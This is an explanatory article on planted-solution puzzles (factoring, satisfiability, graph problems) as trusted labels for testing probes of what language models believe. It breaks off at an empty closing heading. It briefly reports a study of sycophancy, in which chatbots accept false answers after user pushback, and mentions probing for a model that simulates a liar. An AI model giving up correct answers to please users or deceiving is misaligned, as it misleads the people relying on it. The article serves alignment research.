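# Generated puzzles with known answers as trusted labels: factoring, satisfiability and graph problems

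## Why build questions whose answers are already known

A planted puzzle is a problem that a computer program builds around a solution it has already chosen. For example, the program might pick two prime numbers and multiply them. The factors are then known from the start, but someone who sees only the product may have no practical way to find them. In AI safety, planted puzzles could provide trusted labels. A trusted label marks a statement as true or false, and there is strong reason to believe the label without relying on anyone's judgement of the statement. Researchers could use these labels to decide which of several truth-like quantities inside a language model tracks what the model takes to be true. Few published experiments appear to do exactly this with planted puzzles, so most of the evidence comes from cryptography, the theory of random problems and machine-learning work on related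 questions.

### Where human labels run out

Developers train language models partly on example answers that people write and on people's ratings of the models' answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain that a model trained this way can learn to imitate people's mistakes and to write false claims that people rate highly. Both problems may grow as the questions get harder for the raters.

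In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published a 166-page, AI-drafted proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but gained very little understanding from it. A month later the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. At least one was unintelligible to a specialist in its subject, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), and several retractions and amendments followed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, researchers expect that checking the whole collection could take people years.

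Computers can do some of the checking. About 300 of the results came in a formal language that a program can verify line by line, but a verified formal proof may not match the written proof people want checked. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written paper, although Hansen thinks the formal version does contain a solution.

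AI can also substitute for human judges, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys the problems with this. Language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own output. Taking the majority answer from many attempts can entrench an early mistake, because agreement among copies of one model is not independent evidence that the answer is right.

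### Probes and contrast-consistent search

Another approach is to examine the model's internal state instead of what it writes. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and passes them through a stack of layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations.

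*LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical method for training a probe with labels. For each question, the researchers take one correct and one incorrect answer and record the hidden state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) in every layer. They fit a separate probe to each layer to predict which answers are correct, then keep the layer whose probe does best on a separate development set. If the probe scores well on new questions, that layer contains information about correctness that a weighted sum can extract. But the method requires knowing which answers are correct, and such labels are in short supply.

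Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without labels, which they called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They start from a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their bet was that few other features inside a model would behave this way. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions. From each "Yes" activation the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. They then train a probe that gives the two versions the scores p⁺ and p⁻, and choose its weights to make the following quantity small on average:

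(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is small when the two scores add up to nearly 1. The right-hand term penalizes a probe that meets this condition by outputting 0.5 for everything. For a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2, the terms add up to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Misleading examples in the prompt seriously hurt direct accuracy in only one case, that of the model UnifiedQA, where it fell from 80.4% to 70.9% while CCS stayed above 82%. The CCS formula does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both orientations on the test set and reported the better result, so their evaluation used labels for that one binary choice.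 Newer label-free methods score higher. The one in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gets 77.0% on a set of school mathematics problems where CCS gets 67.0%.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) says that the score of such a probe can be read as the model's internal estimate of whether a proposition is true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, gave a short proof that the CCS formula does not justify this reading. Take any yes/no property of questions, and let p⁺ be 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it does not, with p⁻ the reverse. Both terms of the formula are then exactly zero. The proof shows only that these probes exist, and a linear probe might be unable to express most of them, so the group also ran experiments. They added the sentence "Alice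 thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to film reviews, in a prompt that introduced Alice as an expert, and trained probes to classify the reviews. CCS and the other label-free methods learned to predict Alice's opinion and mostly failed to classify the review itself. When the group ended each prompt with a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance.

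Labels do not automatically solve this problem. If researchers train a probe only on cases where the model answers truthfully, the correct answer and the model's output are always the same, so researchers cannot tell from the data which one the probe follows. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this difficulty. The direction such a probe finds is best described as a candidate feature, meaning a quantity read from the model's activations that matches the truth of the statements examined so far.

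### How many candidates are left

In 2022 Collin Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, argued informally that the number of candidates should be small. He considered a future model that has much more knowledge than people but still learns by predicting human text. It would be useful for that model to represent whether an answer is true and whether a human would say it is true. Representing what Bill Gates would say would be of little use unless the prompt asked for it. Burns therefore expected the model to compute only a handful of truth-like features consistently. A search like CCS could list them by finding one, then looking for another that satisfies the same formula but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If one of these features represents what the model believes, the remaining task is to identify which one.

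Burns measured the remaining work in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two candidates, and three bits among eight. He imagined that between 1 and 3 bits would be left at this stage, and thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

Burns proposed to supply those bits without any labels. To tell "what a human would say" from "what the model believes", one can look at questions that only the model can judge. The human feature should be near 50/50 on these, because a human would not know the answer, while the belief feature should give a confident answer. He also considered a third candidate, "what a misaligned AI system would say", and suggested that a model simulating a liar would have to keep track of when it was lying, which might leave signs in its activations.

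Readers objected that people are often confident and wrong, so a feature that simulates a human could be confident too. Burns answered that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. This seems right, and the factors of a large number are a good example, because nobody has a hunch about whether the smaller factor ends in 3 or 7.

A more damaging objection is that far more directions may pass the CCS test than Burns hoped. Suppose a model stores d unrelated facts, each along its own axis, with the true statement at +1 and its negation at −1. Any choice of sign for each axis then produces a direction that gives every statement and its negation opposite, confident scores, and so passes the test perfectly. There are 2ᵈ such directions, so identifying the right one takes d bits of information, where Burns hoped for three. Real models probably do not store facts so neatly,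 but they may well group facts by who believes them, which would still leave many combinations of groups to rule out.

In Burns's proposed test, the researcher does not know the answers and looks only at how confident each candidate is. Verified labels, which his proposal does not use, let the researcher check whether each candidate is right and reject any that is confident but wrong. The number of labels needed depends on how many candidates there are and how often they disagree.

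The nearest published test comes from Canavan and colleagues. They found a large collection of probes without using labels, weighted each one by how well it separated true from false on an easy labelled set of number comparisons, and applied the weighted group to harder tasks. The easy labels were meant to exclude directions unrelated to truth. The variants they tried were more robust to some distracting features, but none was reliably robust to all of them. The easy set contained no hidden solutions, and anyone could have labelled it.

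### Planting a solution

Multiplying the primes 53 and 67 by hand gives 3,551. Someone given only 3,551 can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and will succeed on the sixteenth attempt, at 53. With a four-digit number, factoring takes only minutes longer than multiplying. With primes several hundred digits long, a computer still multiplies them almost instantly, but the publicly known methods for recovering them on ordinary computers take impractically long.

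The pair (53, 67) is the planted solution, 3,551 is the instance, and the program that draws the primes and multiplies them is the generator. The number 53 is also a witness, a piece of information that lets anyone check an answer quickly. Dividing 3,551 by 53 is enough to confirm that 3,551 has a factor between 1 and 60.

A yes/no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It belongs to coNP if every "no" has one. "Does this number have a factor between 1 and k?" belongs to both classes. For 3,551 and k = 50 the answer is "no", and the complete list of prime factors, 53 and 67, proves it, since a computer can quickly confirm that both are prime and that their product is 3,551.

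Satisfiability, or SAT, is a question about logical formulas. Here is a formula with three clauses:

(a or b or not-c) and (not-a or not-b or c) and (not-a or b or c)

Each letter can be true or false, and each entry such as "b" or "not-c" is a literal. The question is whether some setting of the letters makes at least one literal true in every clause. Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies every clause, and that setting is a witness, so SAT is in NP. To plant a solution, a generator picks the setting first, then draws clauses at random and discards any that the setting violates. A "no" is harder to confirm. With three letters one can try all eight settings, but with hundreds of letters there are far too many to try, and complexity theorists generally expect that many formulas without a solution have no short witness showing that none exists.

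Graph problems are a third family. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. In the simplest kind of random graph, the generator tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to draw a line. It can plant a solution by choosing, say, ten points out of several hundred and joining every pair among them. The solver has to find ten points that are all joined to one another, and the list of those ten points is a witness.

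### What makes these labels attractive, and what could spoil them

The label on a planted puzzle is correct by construction, provided the program has no bugs, so nobody needs to understand, solve or judge the instance. The label's correctness also doesn't depend on the puzzle being hard. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow any algorithm for SAT must be in the worst case. Hindustan Times reports that the company released the model's output so that experts could begin to work out what it means. If the disproof holds up, planted formulas might turn out to be easier to solve than people thought, but their labels would still be correct.

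Generated instances can also be new. Most benchmark questions are on the internet along with their answers, and a model may have been trained on both. A program that multiplies randomly chosen 300-digit primes will in practice never produce the same product twice, so the model cannot have memorised the factors.

However, building an instance around a solution can leave statistical traces, known as artifacts, and a model might infer the label from them without solving the puzzle. A probe trained or tested on these puzzles could then detect the artifacts instead of truth.

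The other worry is that the model cannot solve the puzzle either. Burns and colleagues said that their method needs a model that can judge a statement and does so while reading it. Neither the model nor the researcher can factor a 600-digit product, so a feature that reflects the model's beliefs can match the label only by luck. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a ground-truth label describes the world and need not match what the model holds true. This applies to planted labels too, however certain they are. At the other extreme, people can also factor a number like 3,551, so "what a human would say" and "what the model believes" will agree on it and the label cannot separate them. Useful puzzles have to fall between these extremes in difficulty.

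A probe's confidence is a poor guide to whether a question has a correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political value statements, which have no objectively correct answer, and tested whether each method was less confident about the political statements. They measured the share of the overall spread in scores that came from the mathematics, which would be about 50% for a method that did not distinguish the two. None of the methods that worked without labels for the target task reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well.

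## From a planted solution to true and false statements

The generator gets labels from a planted solution by writing statements and using the solution to work out whether each one is true. How many statements it can label this way depends on whether the instance has other solutions.

### What one solution can label

A whole number has only one set of prime factors. A generator that has multiplied 53 by 67 can therefore label any statement about the prime factors of 3,551. "The smaller one ends in 3" is true, "the larger one is above 70" is false, and "they differ by 14" is true. The generator computes each label with a line of arithmetic on numbers it already has.

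Formulas usually have several solutions. The three-clause formula from the previous section,

(a or b or not-c) and (not-a or not-b or c) and (not-a or b or c),

has five. Suppose the generator planted the setting with a and c true and b false. This proves that the formula has a solution, so the statement "some setting satisfies this formula" is true. It does not settle the statement "b is false", because setting all three letters to true also works. In fact each letter is true in some of the five solutions and false in others, so the planted solution labels no statement about a single letter.

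Such a statement has a definite answer only if the letter takes the same value in every solution. Adding the clauses (a or b or c) and (a or not-b or c) removes two of the five solutions. In the three that remain, c is always true, while a and b still vary. "c is true" now follows from the formula, so it can be labeled true. Complexity theorists call a letter like c a frozen variable and a set of frozen variables a backbone.

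The planted solution gives the value that c must have if it is frozen, but it does not prove that c is frozen. To prove that, the generator must show that the formula has no solution with c false. Many statements that a formula has no solution probably have no short proof. The generator can either search for a proof, which may be slow, or build the formula so that a particular variable must be frozen.

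Hemaspaandra and Narváez (2016), in *The Opacity of Backbones*, describe a formula of the latter kind. Take a question for which both "yes" and "no" have quickly checkable witnesses, such as "does 3,551 have a factor between 2 and 60?". Standard methods translate it into two formulas with no variables in common: F-yes, which has a solution exactly when the answer is "yes", and F-no, which has a solution exactly when the answer is "no". Then add a new variable z and write

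(z and F-yes) or (not-z and F-no)

Only one of the two inner formulas has a solution, so z takes the same value in every solution of the whole formula. Anyone can see that z is frozen in this way, but finding its value means answering the factoring question. Hemaspaandra and Narváez prove that if factoring is hard, no fast algorithm can find the value in every such formula. In a variant with many copies of z, at least 49% of the variables are frozen, yet no fast algorithm can always name a frozen set containing even 2% of them. A generator that multiplied the primes itself can read off the value of z.

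### Making false statements

The easiest way to make a false statement about a unique solution is to change one detail of a true statement. For example, "The smaller prime factor of 3,551 ends in 3" becomes "The smaller prime factor of 3,551 ends in 7". The two sentences are a matched pair, meaning they are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a probe cannot separate them by length or vocabulary.

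The replacement has to be plausible, though. Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so if the generator sometimes wrote "ends in 4", a model could reject those statements without factoring. This would be a label leak, an artifact that predicts the label. Digits that are plausible individually can also leak the label. A model could reject "The two prime factors of 3,551 end in 3 and 9" without factoring because 3 × 9 = 27, so the product would end in 7, not 1.

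When an instance has several solutions, changing one may produce another. Flipping b in the planted setting above does this, so a generator that labelled the result "not a solution" would be wrong. The program can prevent this error by substituting the changed values and checking that some clause fails. But a model can do the same check, so it may reject the false answer without being able to find a solution.

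In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used this property deliberately. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to give up a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one, and they wanted false answers that varied in how hard they were to refute. For some questions, a program chose whole-number values for four, six or eight unknowns and built equations that those values satisfy. It then made a false answer by raising or lowering every value by 1 or 2. In one system the solution is x = 0, y = −6, z = 2, w = −1 and the false answer is x = 2, y = −7, z = 4, w = −3. Putting the false values into the equation 5x + y + 3z + 5w = −5 gives 0 on the left instead of −5, which is enough to reject them. Solving the system takes more work as the number of unknowns grows, but checking one equation usually exposes the false answer at every size.

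The same study used logic-grid puzzles, in which clues determine facts such as who lives in which house and who owns which pet. The generator starts from a random arrangement and adds true clues until only that arrangement fits. It then deletes every clue it can while keeping the solution unique. Any claim that contradicts the arrangement is false, and Yang and colleagues measure how hard it is to refute by the smallest number of clues that together contradict it.

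In one puzzle with three houses and five clues, a clue states that the Swede's colour is white. That clue by itself rules out the claim that the Swede's colour is red, so the claim's count is 1. The Dane owns the cat. The claim that the Dane owns the dog is compatible with any three clues, and only a particular set of four rules it out, so its count is 4. Claims about the same puzzle can therefore have different counts, and a claim's count is not the number of reasoning steps that a model takes.

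To certify a count of 16, a solver must show that some set of 16 clues refutes the claim and that no set of 15 does. It confirms the set of 16 directly. A program can rule out smaller sets by trying them all, but the largest puzzles have too many, so the researchers used an indirect argument for those. If deleting a group of clues makes the false claim possible, every refutation must use at least one clue from that group. The solver collects many such groups and shows that no set of 15 clues includes a member of each.

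The count predicted how often eight language models accepted a false answer with their step-by-step reasoning turned off. After a scripted user had pushed the false answer three times, the models accepted it in 6.4% of conversations when one clue refuted it and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. The puzzles with higher counts were also larger, growing from three houses to seven, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the count from the effect of size. But each puzzle came with an easy and a hard question over the same clue list, and every model accepted the false answer more often on the hard question, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points.

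Yang and colleagues graded what the models wrote and did not examine their activations. Still, the measure would be useful for choosing statements to test candidate features on. If a single clue contradicts a false claim, a feature that only detects contradictions between two sentences will match the label. Such a feature is much less likely to match the label when it takes 12 clues to refute the claim.

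### Where "no" answers come from

If a logic-grid puzzle has exactly one solution, adding a claim that is false in that solution produces a new puzzle with no solution. An instance with a unique solution can therefore also supply "no" labels, as long as someone has established that the solution is unique. For the grid puzzles, this took an exact solver, a program that searches until it finds a solution or rules out every possibility.

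Exact solvers give reliable labels but become slow. In *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026) timed CaDiCaL, a state-of-the-art SAT solver, on random formulas with three literals per clause. They set the ratio of clauses to variables at about 4.26, where roughly half of random formulas have a solution and solvers take longest. They recorded the median time to obtain one formula with a solution and one without, and compared it with the time taken by a generator that builds both kinds with known labels.

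| Variables | Draw formulas and solve them | Build formulas with known labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| 200 | 525 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds |
| 250 | 4.1 seconds | 9 milliseconds |
| 500 | about a day (extrapolated) | 19 milliseconds |

Gal and colleagues' generator builds a formula with a solution by first picking a setting of the variables. For each clause, it then chooses how many literals the setting should make true (at least one) and assigns the literals' signs to match. It copies the frequencies of these counts from an existing benchmark so that the new formulas resemble those in the benchmark.

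To build a formula without a solution, the generator plants a contradiction. It picks three variables, say a, b and c, and adds all eight clauses that contain each variable or its negation, from (a or b or c) to (not-a or not-b or not-c). Each of the eight ways to set a, b and c violates exactly one of these clauses, so no setting satisfies them all. The generator then adds other clauses until the formula has the required size. Adding clauses can't make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, so the label stays correct.

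The contradiction is easy to find. A program can group the clauses by the variables they contain and look for three variables that share eight clauses. A formula with 200 variables has about 1.3 million possible trios. If the generator draws 852 clauses uniformly, on average only about 0.28 pairs of clauses will share a trio, and eight clauses will essentially never share one. The "no" labels from this construction are certain to be correct, but a model could learn to predict them by detecting the eight clauses instead of solving the formula.

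Using more variables makes the contradiction less conspicuous. The two clauses (C or y) and (C or not-y) can replace any clause C, because together they require exactly what C required. Splitting repeatedly, with a different variable on each branch, gives eight three-literal clauses over seven variables that still contradict one another, and no trio of variables appears more than twice. However, four pairs of clauses share a trio, far more than the 0.28 pairs expected by chance, though larger versions can be less conspicuous.

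Gal and colleagues built their formulas to train neural networks, not to test probes, and they warn that a model may learn the generator's regularities instead of what makes formulas hard. One of their networks, trained on 10,000 constructed formulas, correctly classified 64.0% of the benchmark's easiest formulas, where guessing would score 50%. Solvers had labelled the benchmark formulas, so spotting an eight-clause contradiction would not have helped.

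Factoring questions, such as whether 3,551 has a factor from 2 to 50, supply "no" answers without a solver or an inserted contradiction. The generator can also translate such a question into a formula whose variables are the binary digits of two unknown factors and whose clauses describe how to multiply them. The formula has no solution, and the known factors provide its label. It is easy to recognise as an encoded multiplication. This is a source fingerprint, an artifact that identifies the generator but not the label, provided that the "yes" formulas come from the same translation. The upper limit of the range could still leak the label, since a low limit makes "no" more likely. To avoid this, the generator can fix the limit first and then choose primes so that the smaller factor falls on either side of it equally often.

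One can also generate a formula with so many random clauses that it almost certainly has no solution, but the other constructions give stronger guarantees.

### A generator's random bits prove its labels

A fast generator can hide a contradiction only so well, because it has to write the contradiction down. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, turned this observation into a theorem about all fast generators. They assume that the generator runs in polynomial time, which is the standard of speed in the definition of NP, and that it never attaches a wrong label. The proof is short:

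1. A generator is a fixed program that reads random bits. If it reads the same bits again, it produces the same instance and the same label.
2. Suppose that it has produced an instance labelled "yes". Give the random bits to someone who doubts the label. That person runs the generator on them and sees the same instance come out with the label "yes".
3. The generator never mislabels anything, so this proves that the answer is "yes". The check is fast because the generator is fast. The list of bits is also short, because a program cannot read more bits than it has steps in which to read them.
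4. The same procedure works for an instance labelled "no".

Every instance the generator can produce therefore has a quickly checkable witness, whichever label it carries, so labelling these instances is in both NP and coNP. The checker doesn't apply to other instances, for which suitable random bits may not exist.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast translation can turn every NP question into an instance of it with the same answer. Suppose that labelling a fast generator's SAT formulas were NP-hard. Then a fast translation would turn any formula with no solution into one of the generator's "no" instances. The random bits that produced that instance would be a short, checkable proof that the original formula has no solution. Since every NP question translates into SAT, every "no" answer to an NP question would have such a proof, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two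 classes to differ. If they do, labelling a fast generator's instances is not NP-hard, even when they are instances of an NP-hard problem such as SAT.

The argument also shows that no fast generator can produce every unsatisfiable formula along with its label, unless NP equals coNP. If one could, the random bits used to generate each formula would serve as a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Yehuda and colleagues derive this from a result that Laura Sanchis proved thirty years earlier in *On the complexity of test case generation for NP-hard problems* (1990).

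The 2020 paper constructs an extreme case of how easy the generated task can become. It starts from a set of strings, R, for which the chance that a fast random program outputs a member shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. The new problem uses strings with one extra bit at the front. The answer is "yes" if the string starts with 1 and the rest is outside R, or if it starts with 0 and the rest is inside R. Whatever fast generator is used, the rest of its string will almost always be outside R, so nearly every generated string that starts with 1 is a "yes" and nearly every one that starts with 0 is a "no". The first bit is therefore enough to label almost all of the generator's output correctly, while labelling an arbitrary string requires deciding whether the rest belongs to R.

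Yehuda and colleagues state that this problem is NP-hard, and there are reasons to doubt it. The proof in their appendix shows that fast programs rarely produce members of R, but it contains no argument that R is NP-hard. The claim also seems to conflict with the belief that factoring is hard on average. If the problem were NP-hard, a fast program could multiply two primes, construct a factoring question whose answer it already had, and translate the question into one of these strings. That program would be a fast generator with correct labels, so the string's first bit would almost always give the answer. Anyone else could then answer factoring questions by translating them and reading one bit. This argument leaves out some details about string lengths, but it suggests that the example proves less than the paper claims. The milder point that a generator can make a hard problem trivial does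 not depend on this example, since the eight-clause contradiction already does this to SAT.

### How much difficulty the theorem removes

The theorem changes nothing for factoring, because factoring questions belong to both NP and coNP no matter who produced the number. Researchers did not expect them to be NP-hard, and cryptographers rely on their difficulty anyway.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. An NP-hard problem can be easy on most instances, and a problem in both NP and coNP can be hard on most of the instances that a particular generator produces. The difficulty that matters for trusted labels is that of the generated instances. Hemaspaandra and Narváez give some evidence that this difficulty can carry over from factoring to formulas. In their construction, if factoring questions are hard with a certain frequency, the frozen variables are hard to evaluate almost as often.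 Their result assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved.

Yehuda and colleagues mainly asked whether a network trained on generated instances can learn to solve the whole problem. Their answer is discouraging, and in a case study on database queries their own network learned a property of the generator instead. Researchers who test candidate features need statements with correct labels that a model cannot guess from the way the program built them, but the instances do not have to represent all of SAT. The theorem does not settle whether generated statements meet this need, and Yehuda and colleagues say that the generated tasks can be trivial but need not be.

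The proof also depends on the assumption that every label is correct. If a generator draws a very dense random formula and labels it "no", the random bits show which clauses it drew but don't prove that no setting satisfies them all. The generator is fast and almost always right, but the proof fails at step 3. In practice, a researcher may still use this method if one wrong label in a billion is acceptable.

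### Generators whose solved instances stay hard

The random bits behind an instance always exist, but other people may not be able to find them. Cryptographers had studied this gap long before, because many of their systems need one person to hold the solution to a problem that nobody else can solve. Accordingly, Cook and Mitchell (1997) treat generating hard instances with known solutions as a separate topic in their survey of hard SAT instances.

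Abadi, Allender and colleagues (1990), in *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*, describe generating solved instances as a game between a generator and an adversary, which can be any fast program. The generator produces an instance together with a witness and shows the adversary only the instance. The adversary wins if it finds any valid witness, even one different from the generator's. The generator is "invulnerable" at level α if every fast adversary loses with probability at least α on infinitely many instance lengths. *Generating Hard, Certified Elements of NP-Complete Sets* (1989) addresses the underlying question of whether it is easier to produce members of a set together with their witnesses than to find a witness for a given member.

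Invulnerable generators are closely related to one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Given a one-way function g, a generator can draw a random input w, compute x = g(w), and present x as the instance and w as the witness. An adversary that found a witness for x would have reversed g. Conversely, for any invulnerable generator, the function that maps its random bits to an instance must be hard to reverse. An adversary that could reverse it would obtain bits that produce the instance, and could run the generator on those bits to get a valid witness.

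In both papers, the random bits serve as a witness. Yehuda and colleagues use the fact that the bits exist, while Abadi and colleagues ask whether a fast program can find them. The two results are compatible because a generator's task can lie in both NP and coNP and still have no fast solver, as appears to be true of factoring the product of large primes.

Abadi and colleagues also show that if any problem in NP has an invulnerable generator, then SAT has one. They first build a universal generator that can run all the others. The requested instance length determines which generator it runs, and it picks the length for that generator at random from a limited range. It runs every generator at infinitely many lengths, so it retains a fixed fraction of the difficulty of any of them. They then translate its instances into formulas. To recover the lost difficulty, they generate instances, run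 a known attack on them, and keep those it fails to crack. Each round raises the level of invulnerability from α to 2α/(1 + α), so a generator at 0.5 goes to 0.67, then 0.8, then 0.89. Hard formulas with known solutions therefore exist if factoring is hard, or if some other generator for an NP problem is invulnerable.

Assuming that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable witnesses have no fast algorithm, may not be enough to prove that invulnerable generators exist. Abadi and colleagues describe a black box such that, if all programs could consult it, P and NP would still differ but a fast adversary could crack every generator. Many standard proof methods work the same way with or without such a box, so none of them can derive invulnerable generators from P ≠ NP alone. For some NP problems, even producing solved instances may be infeasible. In *The Complexity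 of Generating Test Instances*, Karg, Köbler and Schuler (1999) report Watanabe's result that certain search problems have no suitable generator unless two classes of exponential-time problems, RE and NE, are equal.

These results concern whether good generators exist and do not certify any particular one. "Infinitely many lengths" could leave out every length that a researcher would use, and Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not guarantee practical security. They also give examples of natural generators that fail. One draws a list of whole numbers at random, selects a hidden subset, and reveals the subset's total. Finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total is NP-hard in general, but an algorithm by Lagarias and Odlyzko almost always solves these instances when the numbers come from a large enough range. The obvious way of planting a solution in a 3-SAT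 formula also fails when the formula has enough clauses.

The adversary in the game has to find a whole witness, but a true/false statement usually concerns one fact about it, which may be easy to determine even when the witness is hard to find. For example, "Both prime factors of this number are odd" is true of every odd product of two primes, however large. Questions about whether a factor lies in a given range are safer, at least as a group. Someone who could always tell whether a number has a factor between 2 and k could find a 300-digit factor with about 1,000 questions by halving the range each time. If factoring is hard, no fast program can answer all of these questions correctly. Some of them are still easy, such as whether a product of two 300-digit primes has a factor below 1,000, so the generator has to set k close to the actual factor.

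## Factoring: multiplying chosen primes

### Drawing the primes

To find a large prime, a generator draws a random odd number of the required length, tests whether it is prime, and draws another if it isn't. Near a number x, about one in every ln x whole numbers is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 300-digit numbers this is about one in 690, or one in 345 among odd numbers, so the generator tests a few hundred candidates for each prime.

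It can't test them by looking for factors, since that would be about as slow as solving the puzzle. The usual choice is the Miller–Rabin test, which can show that a number is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers, without finding any of its factors. One round on an odd number n goes like this:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. Call the result d and the number of halvings s.
2. Pick a random whole number a between 2 and n − 2, and compute the remainder of aᵈ on division by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round.
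3. Otherwise, square the remainder and reduce it by n again, up to s − 1 times. If n − 1 ever appears, n passes.
4. If it never appears, n is composite.

For n = 91, which is 7 × 13, d = 45 and s = 1. With a = 2, dividing a^d by n leaves a remainder of 57, so 91 is composite. With a = 10, the remainder is 90 and 91 wrongly passes, as it does for 16 of the 88 possible values of a.

A prime always passes. For an odd composite number, at most a quarter of the values of a give the wrong result, so the number passes k independent rounds with probability at most 1/4ᵏ. For 20 rounds this is less than one in a trillion. But the generator tests hundreds of composites for each prime it keeps, and any of them could pass by mistake, so the bound for an accepted number is closer to one in three billion. The real error rate is far lower, because most large composites pass for far fewer than a quarter of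 the values.

To rule out error, a researcher can build each large prime from smaller ones in a way that also proves it is prime. Švenda, Nemec and colleagues (2016) found in *The Million-Key Question* that the cryptographic library Nettle does this.

The generator then multiplies its two primes. As with 53 and 67, it can label most simple statements about them with a little arithmetic. Some are harder, such as "The smaller prime minus 1 has a prime factor above 10¹⁰⁰". This is either true or false, but finding out which may require factoring another 300-digit number.

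### What it costs to factor the product

Small products are easy to factor. Stamm-Wilbrandt's *RSA_numbers* reports that a desktop processor factored a 59-digit number in one second, a 79-digit number in 70 seconds and a 110-digit number in just under 14 hours. *"Major key alert!" Anomalous keys in Tor relays* (Kadianakis, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) reports that another team used rented cloud computers to factor 512-bit numbers (about 155 digits) in under four hours for $75 each.

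The public factoring records come from challenge numbers that RSA Security began publishing in 1991. These numbers imitate the keys of RSA, a widely used encryption system in which each public key contains a product of two secret primes. From 2020 the record was RSA-250, which has 250 digits, or 829 bits. Schneier (2020) reports in *RSA-250 Factored* that factoring it took about 2,700 core-years (years of work by a single processor core).

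Two engineers factored larger numbers in September 2026. Eric Lu of the start-up Cognition factored RSA-260 (862 bits). The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days and cost an estimated $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Stephen Weis of Anthropic reported factoring RSA-896 (896 bits) in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years of computation. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* describes this as the largest publicly verifiable result. Both engineers used AI agents to help adapt existing software to GPUs, and neither claimed a new factoring algorithm.

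Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) gives an estimate of 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years for 1,024 bits. A product of two 300-digit primes has nearly 2,000 bits. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take roughly ten billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260.

A puzzle set contains many numbers of the same length, and an attacker can share some of the factoring work between them. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), Google DeepMind's AI agents found a way to factor each additional 1,024-bit number with one-thirtieth of the work needed by earlier methods that share work in this way.

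All these figures describe the best methods that people have published. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. The theorems that mathematicians do have are upper limits on the time that factoring needs, usually in the form

exp(c × (ln N)ᵃ × (ln ln N)¹⁻ᵃ)

where N is the number to factor. With a = 1 the time grows exponentially with the length of N, and with a = 0 it grows only as a power of the length. In 1992 Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved a limit with a = 1/2 and c = 1. In November 2026 Google published a proof by its AI system Cogentic that claims a = 1/3 and c = 105. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) notes that the result still needs checking and does not break RSA in practice. The large constant helps to explain why. For a 2,048-bit number, and ignoring smaller terms, the older formula gives about 10⁴⁴ steps and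 the new one about 10¹⁹²¹, whereas simply trying every possible factor takes at most about 10³⁰⁸. The new limit is better only for vastly longer numbers.

The same month, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast factoring algorithm. No company has published one, and the cryptography paper Anthropic released on 30 November did not concern RSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*.

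### Questions that the product itself answers

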